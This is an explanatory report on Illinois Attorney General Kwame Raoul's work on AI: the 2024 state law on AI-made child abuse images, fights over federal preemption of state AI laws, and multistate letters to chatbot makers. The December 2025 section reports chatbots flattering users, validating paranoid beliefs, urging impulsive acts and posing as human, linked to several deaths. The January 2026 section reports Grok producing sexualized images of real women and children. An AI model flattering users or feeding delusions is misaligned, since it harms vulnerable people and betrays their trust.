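# Kwame Raoul, Illinois Attorney General, on AI, Children's Safety and State Authority

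## Raoul's office, its powers and the first AI measures, 2004 to 2024

Kwame Raoul, a lawyer and Democratic politician, has been Attorney General of Illinois since January 2019. The attorney general is the state's elected chief legal officer and can sue companies on behalf of the public. Since 2023, Raoul has initiated a state law on AI-made images of child sexual abuse, joined warnings to chatbot companies about harm to children, and opposed federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI. Much of this record consists of letters that dozens of attorneys general signed together. Other offices may have drafted the text, so Raoul's own statements are a better guide to what he thinks.

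Raoul worked as a prosecutor in Cook County, which includes Chicago, and practiced employment and labor law. He was appointed to the Illinois Senate on November 6, 2004, taking the seat Barack Obama gave up for the U.S. Senate, and served for 14 years. In an early consumer protection effort, he backed a crackdown on payday lenders. He chaired the Judiciary Committee and was vice chair of the Criminal Law Committee, which may help explain why his most concrete early step on AI was a criminal bill.

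In 2018 Raoul won an eight-way Democratic primary for attorney general with 30% of the vote, ahead of former governor Pat Quinn, and then beat the Republican Erika Harold with just under 55%. He won again in 2022 with a similar share. He won a third term on November 3, 2026, as Law360 reported in *Raoul Remains Illinois' Attorney General*, with 62% against the Republican Robert Fioretti. Democrats have held all six statewide executive offices since 2019, according to WTTW News' *Illinois Democrats Keep Control of Statewide Offices* (2026), so Raoul has worked with a governor of his own party throughout his tenure.

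### What the office can do about a technology company

According to the Illinois Attorney General's description of the office, the state constitution makes the attorney general "the legal officer of the State" and leaves the details to statute. The statute gives the attorney general a limited role in criminal matters. County prosecutors, called State's Attorneys, bring most criminal cases. The Illinois General Assembly directs the attorney general to advise those prosecutors, help at trial when the public interest requires it, and investigate when they ask.

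The stronger tool against a company is a civil law, the Consumer Fraud and Deceptive Business Practices Act (Consumer Fraud Act), which outlaws unfair or deceptive practices in trade or commerce. The Illinois General Assembly defined deception to include false promises and misrepresentation. It also includes hiding or leaving out a material fact, one that would matter to a customer's decision, if the company intends others to rely on the omission. The state does not have to show that the practice misled or harmed anyone.

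Raoul can investigate before filing suit if a single consumer complains in writing or if he believes an inquiry would serve the public interest. He can then demand a report under oath, question people under oath and examine company records. The Illinois General Assembly gave the attorney general these powers in section 3 of the Act, and section 4 adds subpoenas and the power to make rules with the force of law. *State Attorney General Civil Investigative Demands*, a guide for businesses by the law firm Kelley Drye, gives a 2022 example in which the Illinois office subpoenaed Energy Acquisitions Group over deceptive marketing.

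If the case goes to court, a judge can order the company to stop, make it repay customers and, at the extreme, end its right to do business in Illinois. The Illinois General Assembly's *Injunctive relief; restitution; and civil penalties* caps the ordinary civil penalty at $50,000 per defendant, a small sum for a large AI company. If the court finds intent to defraud, the cap becomes $50,000 per violation, and the total for a product with millions of users could be very large, depending on how the court counts violations. The same section allows up to $10,000 more for each violation against a person aged 65 or older, but has no matching provision for children.

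None of these sections mentions AI. To use them against a chatbot company, the office has to describe the harm as a trade practice, such as advertising the product as safe when the company knew otherwise, or keeping quiet about a danger that parents would have wanted to know about. Raoul's office sued the social media company Meta, and the case ended in a settlement. Illinois did not pass a law aimed at the developers of the most powerful AI models until 2026.

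A valid federal statute preempts, or overrides, any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a field at all. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, for example, blocks most state claims that would treat a website as the publisher of what its users post. Congress had passed no comparable statute for AI when Raoul took up the subject in 2023.

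The attorney general can also propose laws to the General Assembly, where a legislator has to sponsor them. *Attorney General Raoul Highlights New Laws* (Illinois Attorney General, 2024) lists four laws that started in Raoul's office and were due to take effect on January 1, 2025. Some of the office's work needs no legal power, such as the guide to misinformation it published for voters in 2024.

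### How attorneys general write a letter together

States often choose to investigate or sue together, in what is called a "multistate." According to Kelley Drye's *State AGs Highlight Changes to NAAG and Multistate Enforcement for 2023*, Raoul explained and defended the practice at a conference as co-chair of the consumer protection committee of the nonpartisan National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), a role he shared with Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee.

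A multistate letter states a position or warning shared by the many attorneys general who sign it, and it has no legal force of its own. State offices, not NAAG, draft these letters and use the association to organize calls and collect signatures, as Kelley Drye explains. The rules in NAAG (2025) require at least two Democratic and two Republican sponsors before the association will circulate a draft. NAAG then sends it out with a "Dear Colleague" letter that summarizes it, and other offices have at least ten business days to decide. If a bipartisan group of at least 36 attorneys general approves, the position can become NAAG's own.

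Once a draft letter is in circulation, nobody can change it, "even grammatically", according to NAAG (2026). Any correction voids the signatures and restarts the process. An attorney general who dislikes a paragraph can therefore sign anyway, stay out, or ask the lead states to start again. Raoul's signature on a letter that other states led is good evidence that he accepted the position, but much weaker evidence that he would have chosen those words or put that issue first.

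A letter to a company can also help prepare for a lawsuit. It takes few resources and may get the company to change without going to court. If the company doesn't change, it will find it harder to claim it didn't know of the problem. In Illinois, what a company knew bears on whether it intended to deceive, and that intent can determine which penalty cap applies. The signatures also give the company a rough idea of how many states might sue. Attorneys general sent chatbot companies a warning of this kind in August 2025. The first AI letter considered here could not lead to a lawsuit in this way because it went to Congress, and no attorney general can sue Congress to make it pass a law.

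### The September 2023 letter to Congress

On September 5, 2023, 54 attorneys general asked congressional leaders to act on the use of AI to exploit children. They came from all 50 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means sexual images of children, including images made or altered with AI, and the letter divided the AI-made kind into three types:

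- images that alter the likeness of a child whom nobody has physically abused, so that the child appears in a scene of abuse;
- images that recreate a real victim of abuse in new scenes;
- images of a child who does not exist, which still feed the market for such material.

The coalition asked Congress to set up an expert commission to study "the means and methods of AI" that offenders can use against children (quoted in Fortune, 2023). It also wanted existing restrictions on CSAM to cover AI-generated images by name, which Axios' *Attorneys general* (2023) described as a call for an explicit prohibition. Since 2003, the federal definition of child pornography had included computer images "indistinguishable" from those of a real minor, but the coalition wanted wording that left less room for dispute.

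NAAG (2023) lists Mississippi, North Carolina, Oregon and South Carolina as the letter's lead states and Illinois among the other signatories. Raoul's press release, Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Urges Congress to Study and Respond to Harmful Effects* (2023), describes the other jurisdictions as "joining Raoul", which is common wording in such releases but could mislead a reader about who drafted the letter. In a statement in the release, Raoul said that AI could transform "nearly every segment of our economy", that it also brought new threats to children, and that Congress "must act now" to understand the dangers and set safeguards. He did not call for a halt to the technology, and his statement added no detail to the coalition's requests.

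### The 2024 Illinois law on AI-made abuse images

House Bill 4623, which bans AI-made CSAM, began in Raoul's office and became Public Act 103-0825. Rep. Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz filed it on January 30, 2024, and Sen. Mary Edly-Allen carried it in the Senate. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 4623* (2024) records votes of 113–0 in the House and 58–0 in the Senate, Governor JB Pritzker's approval on August 9, and an effective date of January 1, 2025. By the count in MultiState's *Illinois Governor Signs Four AI Bills into Law*, Illinois was the 19th state to ban such material specifically.

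The law has separate offenses for images of real children and wholly generated images. For real children, it extended the existing child pornography statute to any depiction of part of an actual child who, "by manipulation, creation, or modification", appears to engage in sexual activity. This covers the first two types from the 2023 letter. Under the definitions in the Illinois General Assembly's *Child pornography*, "depict by computer" includes generating, so making such an image is a crime, as are sharing and possessing it. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the image is obscene.

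The law created a new offense, the Illinois General Assembly's *Obscene depiction of a purported child*, which covers images of a child who may not exist. Prosecutors must prove that an average person, applying community standards, would find that the image appeals to a prurient (roughly, unhealthy sexual) interest and shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way. They must also prove that the image as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

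This extra burden comes from *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). A 1996 federal act had banned any image that "appears to be" of a minor in sexual conduct, whether or not a real child was involved, and the U.S. Supreme Court struck down that ban under the First Amendment. The Court had earlier let governments ban child pornography because producing it injures real children, but it reasoned that a wholly virtual image records no crime and creates no victim in its production. The First Amendment does not protect obscene material, however, and the Illinois test for obscenity follows the one the Court set out in *Miller v. California* (1973). *Ashcroft* did not address altered images of identifiable children, though the Court remarked that they implicate the interests of real children.

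Raoul's public case for the law looks legally incomplete in light of that decision. In *Attorney General Raoul's Legislation on Use of Artificial Intelligence Child Sexual Abuse* (Illinois Attorney General, 2024), he argued that predators use AI-made images "to lure and groom minors" and that the state had to act "before technology outpaces our ability to distinguish" them from real ones. Federal lawyers made versions of both arguments in 2002, and the Court rejected them. The second argument is stronger now. Justice Clarence Thomas, who agreed with the result in *Ashcroft*, left open whether a ban might stand if technology ever let defendants escape conviction by claiming that real images were computer-made, and image generators have brought that possibility much closer. Still, a law based only on Raoul's reasons would have invited the challenge that the federal act lost. The obscenity test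 gives the Illinois offense a firmer legal basis.

Amendments also narrowed the bill as it went through the House. The original version made it a crime to produce or possess an obscene depiction of a purported child, including cartoons and animation. The amendments removed the references to producing, possessing, cartoons and animation, along with a requirement that offenders register as sex offenders. The change from "possess" to "obtain" probably reflects *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that a state cannot punish the mere private possession of obscene material at home. Raoul's press release describes the law as a ban on using AI "to create" images that involve real children or obscene imagery. That is accurate for images of real children, but for wholly generated images the offense covers receiving, obtaining, viewing and sharing. A court would have to decide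 whether a person who generates such an image for private use has "obtained" it.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Non-consensual dissemination of sexually explicit digitized depictions* also makes it a felony to share a realistic sexual fake of an identifiable person of any age when the sharer knows, or should know, that the person did not consent.

The table gives the penalties for a first offense where the child is, or appears to be, 13 or older. Class X, the heaviest felony class below first-degree murder, carries 6 to 30 years in prison. Class 4, the lightest, carries 1 to 3 years.

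| Image | Making | Sharing | Obtaining or possessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real child, including altered images | Class 1; Class X for video | Class 1; Class X for video | Class 3; Class 2 for video |
| Obscene image of a purported child | Not listed as an offense | Class 1 | Class 3 to obtain or view; simple possession not listed |
| Sexual fake of an identifiable person, shared without consent | Not covered | Class 4 | Not covered |

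If the child is under 13, sharing rises to a Class X felony and obtaining or possessing to a Class 2 felony, whether the child is real or generated. The offenses target individual users more than AI companies. The new sections exempt online services from liability arising solely from content "provided by another person". That wording does not clearly protect a company whose own model generates the image, though prosecutors would still have to prove the company knew what the image contained.

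### What followed

Legislators soon narrowed the purported-child offense again. The Illinois General Assembly's *Obscene depiction of a purported child*, as first enacted, covered any image that "appears to depict" a minor, a phrase close to the federal wording struck down in *Ashcroft*. Since March 21, 2025, it has covered only images that an ordinary person would take for pictures of an actual child. This change excludes crude or plainly artificial images and makes the offense easier to defend in court. A later act replaced the term "child pornography" with "child sexual abuse material" across Illinois statutes without changing the meaning.

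It is harder to establish how often prosecutors use the new offense. Raoul's office runs the Illinois Internet Crimes Against Children Task Force, a network of more than 185 law enforcement agencies. In August 2024 the office reported that the task force had received more than 46,150 online tips since 2019 and taken part in more than 755 arrests, and that reports had risen 46% from 2022 to 2023. These totals do not count AI-made images separately, and they all predate the law, so they cannot show whether it has changed the caseload.

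The request to Congress has made less progress. Raoul was one of 44 attorneys general who endorsed a bill to create the commission they had asked for, the Child Exploitation and Artificial Intelligence Expert Commission Act of 2024, as Legal Newsline's *Attorneys general endorse act addressing AI-driven child exploitation* reported. The bill did not become law before that Congress ended in January 2025. The Take It Down Act, enacted in May 2025, addresses a related problem by making it a federal crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-made fakes. It does not cover AI-made images of children who do not exist.

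## Opposition to federal limits on state AI laws, from May 2025

Raoul had asked Congress in 2023 to act on AI. In May 2025 House Republicans instead added a moratorium on state AI laws to H.R. 1, the budget bill known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems", meaning software whose scores or recommendations materially influence or replace human decisions. Raoul signed a letter against this plan and another against a second attempt that November. Both attempts failed, and the dispute moved to the White House, federal agencies and a new set of bills.

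### The House moratorium, May to July 2025

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the moratorium on May 14, and the full House passed the budget bill containing it on May 22. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025), a guide by two supporters of preemption, explains that a budget bill needs only 51 votes in the Senate, where most contested bills need 60. But the Byrd rule lets senators strike provisions that have little to do with the budget. The National Conference of State Legislatures argued that the moratorium broke this rule because its main effect was to limit state authority.

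Raoul and 39 other attorneys general wrote to Congress on May 16, between the two House votes. In *Attorney General Raoul Joins Bipartisan Coalition Urging Congress to Oppose Efforts* (Illinois Attorney General, 2025), Raoul said that people were already using AI to create CSAM and to try to interfere in elections, and that states "need the flexibility to respond". The coalition argued more broadly that states had developed their AI laws over years of consultation, and that Congress would be removing those protections without any federal rules to replace them.

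On June 5 the Senate Commerce Committee released a softer version, under which states could keep regulating AI but would lose federal broadband subsidies if they did. Tying the proposal to spending probably helped with the Byrd rule. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the proposal.

Besides the attorneys general, state lawmakers, consumer advocates and some Republicans fought the moratorium, as eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* recounts. *On AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States Off at the Knees* (Hester and Marcus, 2025), by a Maryland state senator and a cognitive scientist, adapts an open letter that legislators from six other states co-signed. The margin exaggerates how many senators disliked the idea itself. Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee chair, was among the 99 even though he had promised a ten-year moratorium in a bill of his own.

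### Which Illinois laws the moratorium would have blocked

Under an exception to the proposed federal limits, states could still have enforced a requirement on AI if it applied in the same way to other systems that did comparable work. The Consumer Fraud Act, Raoul's main tool against companies, fits this exception easily because it forbids deception by any business. He could still have sued a chatbot company for advertising a dangerous product as safe, but he probably could not have used his rulemaking power under the Act to impose duties on chatbots alone.

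House Bill 3773, a 2024 Illinois law on AI in hiring, was more at risk from the moratorium. It forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups, or to use zip codes as a stand-in for those groups. Employers must also tell workers when they use AI in employment decisions. In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Haykel (2025) rated the law as likely void under the moratorium. This rating is clearly right for the notice requirement, since an employer that doesn't use AI has no equivalent duty.

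It is less clear whether the federal limits would have blocked the hiring law's ban on discrimination. Frazier and Thierer argue that general privacy statutes would remain in force and only their AI-specific additions would be blocked. If courts took the same view of hiring, a rejected applicant could still have sued under the older parts of the Illinois Human Rights Act. But without the notice, the applicant might never have learned that software was involved.

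The 2024 ban on AI-made CSAM (Public Act 103-0825) would almost certainly have survived the bill that the House passed, because that version exempted any provision that imposes criminal liability and the offenses in the Illinois act are felonies. Raoul had some reason to worry when he gave his warning six days before House passage, since the committee's text had no such exception. Even then, prosecutors would have had a good argument that the ban fell under the exception for general laws. For images of real children, a person who alters a photo with ordinary editing software commits the same crime under the Illinois act as one who uses an AI image generator.

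As Haykel points out, the Senate committee's version dropped the criminal exception. This change would have made that argument necessary again. However, the penalty would have been the loss of broadband money, and the ban itself would have stayed enforceable.

CSAM was therefore a weak example for Raoul's case, at least against the text the House passed. The moratorium was a much greater threat to laws that Illinois had not yet enacted. One pending bill, the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act, would have required AI developers to make special reports and undergo regular outside audits. None of the exceptions would have protected that bill or the law on frontier AI developers that Illinois passed in 2026.

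### The defense bill, November 2025

Supporters of preemption tried again with the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which attracts unrelated provisions because Congress reliably passes it. This time President Donald Trump publicly asked Congress to include a ban on state AI laws. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had called for national standards in place of 50 sets of state rules, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws*.

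On November 25, Raoul and 35 other attorneys general asked congressional leaders to reject the plan. Letitia James of New York led the effort with colleagues from North Carolina, Utah and New Hampshire. The coalition described AI that feeds the delusions of vulnerable users, helps criminals imitate grandchildren in phone scams, has inappropriate conversations with children and encourages self-harm. It also cited existing state laws on deepfakes, spam calls and software that landlords use to set rents, according to the National Association of Attorneys General.

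Raoul's own statement repeated his two examples from May, CSAM and election interference. He also accused Congress of trying "to limit what states can and should do" when it should have been writing its own rules, and asked it to "work with states." He was objecting to preemption without federal protections, which left him room to support a federal law later.

Congress left the provision out of the final defense bill. As in the summer, the attorneys general had allies, including the Republican governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. Raoul's office, however, had credited only him and his fellow attorneys general with the first defeat, writing in *Attorney General Raoul Pushes Back on Latest Attempt by Congress* (Illinois Attorney General, 2025) that they had "successfully opposed" the earlier ban.

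### The executive order and the agencies

On December 11, 2025, Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365, which directed the U.S. attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws that conflict with the administration's policy. As far as federal law allows, states with such laws would become ineligible for federal broadband money not needed for building networks.

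An executive order cannot cancel a state law. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote that month that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). A court can block a state law that violates the Constitution or conflicts with valid federal law. The order therefore relied on lawsuits, financial pressure and the prospect of federal agencies claiming powers of their own.

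The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had already announced in September that it was looking into preempting state AI laws. On December 17, Raoul and 22 other attorneys general told the FCC that it had no authority to do so and that preemption would harm the states. National Law Review's *State AG's Oppose FCC's Efforts to Preempt State Laws Regulating AI* (2025) quotes California's Rob Bonta as arguing that state officials are often the first to receive complaints and spot new threats.

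The coalition shrank from 40 signers in May to 36 in November and 23 in December, and it became more Democratic. Six offices signed in May but not in November, and Republicans held five of them: Arkansas, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Virginia. Only two Republicans, from Tennessee and Utah, signed the FCC comment. Trump's support for preemption may have made some Republicans reluctant to sign, but a technical agency filing may also attract fewer signers than a letter to Congress.

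The main test of the order so far has been in Colorado, whose 2024 AI Act was meant to prevent discrimination by AI in housing, employment and education. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over it. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers. EPIC complained that the new law removed important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have hastened this retreat, but they can't fully explain it, because industry had opposed the 2024 law for some time and Polis, a Democrat, had supported the moratorium in 2025.

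On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) suggested in a draft policy statement that federal law already overrides a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the agency has no power to preempt state law.

Illinois kept legislating after the order. Six months later, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported that Illinois was among the states doing more to regulate AI, despite the president's warning. Broadband Breakfast's November 29, 2026 review of the federal effort reported no lawsuit against an Illinois AI law.

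### From a three-year ban to a federal minimum, 2026

In June 2026, Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a more serious proposal, a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them.

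Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft also contained federal rules. AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and pay for independent audits twice a year. Developers would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the bill did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

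Technology companies praised the draft and consumer groups criticized it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it. They pointed out that the draft would block state laws on the development of any AI model, although its main safety rules applied only to the most powerful ones. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* quotes their warning that the ban could reach laws on models trained on "child abuse content". The draft might have stopped Illinois from regulating the training of image generators, but it would not have affected the state's 2024 offenses, which concern what people do with images. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but judged that its preemption clause would make it do more harm than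 good.

On July 23 the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act with a narrower clause, which would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for openness about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, and protect minors. These exceptions would cover most of what Raoul had defended in 2025. The main Illinois law at risk is the state's 2026 frontier AI law, which the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan lists as one of the clause's targets. The word "new" could still cause a dispute over laws that states passed before the federal act.

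On November 19 Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum and stricter state laws would stand. Raoul and 25 other attorneys general had made a similar request in September, asking for federal AI rules that preserve state oversight, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026).

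As of early December 2026, no federal statute preempts state AI laws in general. House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Senators were negotiating a separate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and plan many AI bills (AsiaOne, *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress*, 2026). A federal ban on state AI laws without replacement rules now looks unlikely, but federal rules that displace some state laws remain quite possible.

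### The arguments over preemption

The coalition's main objection in 2025 was that Congress would abolish state AI laws and leave a gap. Frazier and Thierer reply that laws on deception, discrimination and defective products would still apply, and that Congress has limited state rules this way before. In 1996 it barred state and local rules that kept companies from offering telecommunications services, and in 1998 it stopped discriminatory taxes on online commerce. It did not create a new regulatory system in either case, and Frazier and Thierer credit this restraint for the internet's success. The state lawmakers who opposed the 2026 draft draw the opposite lesson from social media, where they believe weak rules left families exposed.

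The reply about existing law is correct about fraud, but general laws mostly forbid misconduct and seldom require precautions. The Consumer Fraud Act doesn't require a company to have its models audited, or an employer to reveal that software screened a job applicant. The objection is weaker against the FRONTIER Act, which would block state rules only in areas where it sets federal ones.

Supporters of preemption have a stronger point about cost. Legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, most of them in the states. A large company can pay lawyers to track 50 sets of rules, but a startup may not be able to. Developers also usually offer the same model nationwide, so one strict state can set the terms for everyone. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce partly to deal with such problems. Even Haykel, whose employer campaigned against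 preemption, accepts that uniform rules could help smaller firms.

But most of those bills never become law, and the ones on frontier AI that pass are fairly similar. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that follow existing industry practice passed. The patchwork is therefore less burdensome for frontier developers than the number of bills suggests. The similarity also makes a national standard easier to write, which helps supporters of federal limits. State laws on hiring, privacy and disclosure affect many more companies, and the case for uniform rules is probably stronger there.

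Hester and Marcus also argued that the moratorium probably violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government. This is one of the weaker objections. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot simply order states not to pass laws and that valid preemption must regulate private parties. But the Court approved of the 1978 airline deregulation law, which bars states from regulating fares, because in effect it gives airlines a right to set their own. Defenders of the moratorium could have made the same argument about AI companies.

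The coalition also claims that states act faster than the federal government. Illinois's record supports this. Its CSAM law took just over six months from filing to signature, while the federal commission that Raoul wanted was never created. But acting quickly carries a risk, as in Colorado, which passed a broad law in 2024 and had to replace it two years later. Speed matters most when harm is already occurring, as the attorneys general said it was in both letters.

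Supporters of federal limits also fear that state rules will slow American developers in their competition with other countries, above all China. Trump's order aims for American "global AI dominance" through a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The concern is reasonable for a rule that delays the release of a powerful model. It has little relevance to a ban on abuse images or a requirement to notify job applicants, and the 2026 bills partly reflect this distinction by leaving states to regulate how people use AI.

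The two sides have moved closer on enforcement. In June, Trahan's office defended shared enforcement, arguing that the federal government should not be "a single point of failure" (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). Under the FRONTIER Act, Raoul could opt in to receive developers' safety reports and sue for up to $1 million per violation per day, far more than the Consumer Fraud Act allows.

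The drawback is that Illinois might have to enforce a standard it could not raise. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, raised this objection to the June draft, saying it would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum. Floor preemption would address the objection, but someone would have to decide whether each state law is "more protective" than the federal one. A state law that requires fewer audits but faster incident reports, for example, would be hard to classify.

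## Warnings to chatbot companies about harm to children, August 2025 to January 2026

While Raoul was asking Congress to leave state AI laws alone, he also pressed AI companies to address harm to children and other users. He signed three multistate letters to them between August 2025 and January 2026, co-leading the first and joining the other two.

### August 2025: Meta's rules for its chatbots

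On August 14, 2025, Reuters reported that an internal Meta document setting rules for the company's chatbots allowed them to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages allowing this erroneous and said it had removed them after Reuters asked about them.

Eleven days later, 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and 12 other recipients, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and smaller makers of "companion" chatbots, which people use as friends or romantic partners. One of the smaller companies was Character Technologies, whose app Character.AI lets users chat with invented characters.

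Raoul led the effort with Jeff Jackson of North Carolina, Alan Wilson of South Carolina and Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. The four were evenly split between Democrats and Republicans. The letter is better evidence of Raoul's priorities than letters he only signed, although any of the four offices could have drafted it.

The coalition's main legal argument was that conduct that would be unlawful for a person "is not excusable simply because it is done by a machine" (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025). This is persuasive as a moral principle but incomplete as law. Most serious crimes require intent or knowledge, so a prosecutor would have to show what people at the company knew or intended. Meta's document was damaging because employees had considered the behavior in advance and approved it. The argument is weaker against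 a company whose model starts such a conversation unexpectedly, at least until someone warns the company. The attorneys general seem to have understood this, since they ended by promising consequences for companies that "knowingly harm kids".

They also argued that companies see data on how children use chatbots before anyone else, and so are best placed to prevent harm. They admitted that social media had hurt children partly because "government watchdogs did not do their job fast enough".

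The letter contains no deadline, request for a reply or reference to a specific statute. Raoul's office described it as a demand for guardrails against sexualizing children, but most of the text is a vaguer appeal to companies to use good judgment and to "err on the side of child safety, always".

Raoul's own statement in *Attorney General Raoul Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (Illinois Attorney General, 2025) focused on social media. He said that its addictive features had contributed to a mental health crisis among young people, and that AI-generated content was now adding a danger whose full impact "is likely still unknown". "Children are not guinea pigs," he said. He appears to see chatbots as a continuation of the social media problem, which was also the subject of his office's case against Meta.

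### December 2025: sycophantic and delusional outputs

Forty-two attorneys general sent the same 13 recipients a much more detailed letter on December 9, 2025, and it became public the next day, as Reuters' *Big Tech warned over AI 'delusional' outputs by US attorneys general* (2025) reported. Pennsylvania, New Jersey, West Virginia and Massachusetts led the coalition, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter to A.I* (2025). Raoul signed the letter, but two of his August co-leaders, Jackson and Skrmetti, did not.

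The state attorneys general (2025) objected to sycophantic and delusional chatbot replies. They defined sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, for example by flattering users, validating their doubts, fueling their anger or urging them to act on impulse. They defined a delusional output as one that is false or likely to mislead the user, including any in which the chatbot presents itself as human.

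Sycophancy can result from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method many developers use, in which people rate a model's replies and the company trains the model to produce replies that score well. People often prefer to hear that they are right, so the model can learn to agree with them. The coalition cited research on this effect and a May 2025 OpenAI post about a ChatGPT update that had made the chatbot too eager to please.

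The definition of delusional output is too broad. It covers an ordinary mistake about a date as well as a reply confirming to a paranoid user that his enemies are real. Most of the demands concern harmful outputs, but one is that companies publicize changes to their training whenever they detect a sycophantic or delusional output. Taken literally, that could require an announcement after every factual error.

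The coalition linked chatbots to six deaths:

- a 76-year-old from New Jersey;
- a 35-year-old from Florida;
- a 56-year-old Connecticut man who killed himself and his 83-year-old mother;
- a 14-year-old from Florida and a 16-year-old from California, who both died by suicide.

It also mentioned domestic violence, poisonings and hospital stays for psychosis. The evidence for the deaths was mostly news reports, plus an early order in one lawsuit. Eight of the coalition's ten examples of conversations with children came from one report about Character.AI by ParentsTogether Action, an advocacy group that tested the app with accounts registered to children. The examples are good evidence of what the app would say to a child, but they don't show how often real children had such conversations. The attorneys general added that many of their offices had received similar complaints.

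The coalition made 16 demands. It wanted companies to test models for harmful sycophantic and delusional outputs before release, recall products whose outputs they could not control, and keep a warning on the screen where users type. A recall can be practical, since OpenAI had withdrawn its sycophantic update within days. Companies would also have to accept outside audits, tell users when they had seen harmful outputs, and separate safety decisions from revenue goals. They had until January 16, 2026, to commit to these changes.

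The attorneys general listed the legal duties they thought the companies might be breaking, which they had not done in August. State laws require companies to warn users of risks, avoid selling defective products, refrain from unfair or deceptive practices, and protect children's privacy online. The coalition added that developers might face criminal charges if their chatbots encourage a crime or give mental health advice without a license. Inside Investigator pointed out that many of these laws are not specific to AI. The 2025 preemption proposals would therefore have left most of them in force.

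The coalition cited statutes from several states, including Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Kentucky, but none from Illinois. The omission is a little surprising because Illinois had banned AI therapy in August 2025. However, the state's professional licensing department enforces that ban, and the Consumer Fraud Act, which Raoul enforces, already covers deceptive practices.

### How the companies responded

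Any company replies to the January deadline do not appear to be public. Some companies changed their products around this time. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. In December OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, the written rules for how its models should behave. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at O'Melveny, treats both changes as preparation for possible investigations.

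The changes were only partly due to the letters. Character.AI acted two months after the August letter, but families were already suing it, and the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into chatbots and children in September. Neither change comes close to meeting the 16 demands, which would have opened the companies' models and internal decisions to outsiders.

### January 2026: Grok's sexualized images

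The third letter concerned images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Around the start of 2026, users of the social media platform X were asking Grok to "undress" women and children in photographs. Bloomberg reported in early January that Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, had counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour over one 24-hour period. That is roughly 160,000 in a day. She counted all suggestive images, so her figure does not show how many depicted children or people who had not consented.

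xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. It then said on January 14 that it would stop Grok from editing photographs there to put real people in revealing clothing. On January 23, Raoul and 34 other attorneys general wrote that these steps appeared to have reduced the volume but were not enough. They asked xAI to explain how it would make Grok incapable of producing such images, remove those it had already made, and let users decide whether Grok could edit their content. Because xAI had marketed Grok's permissiveness, they argued that the ability to make these images seemed to be "a feature, not a bug".

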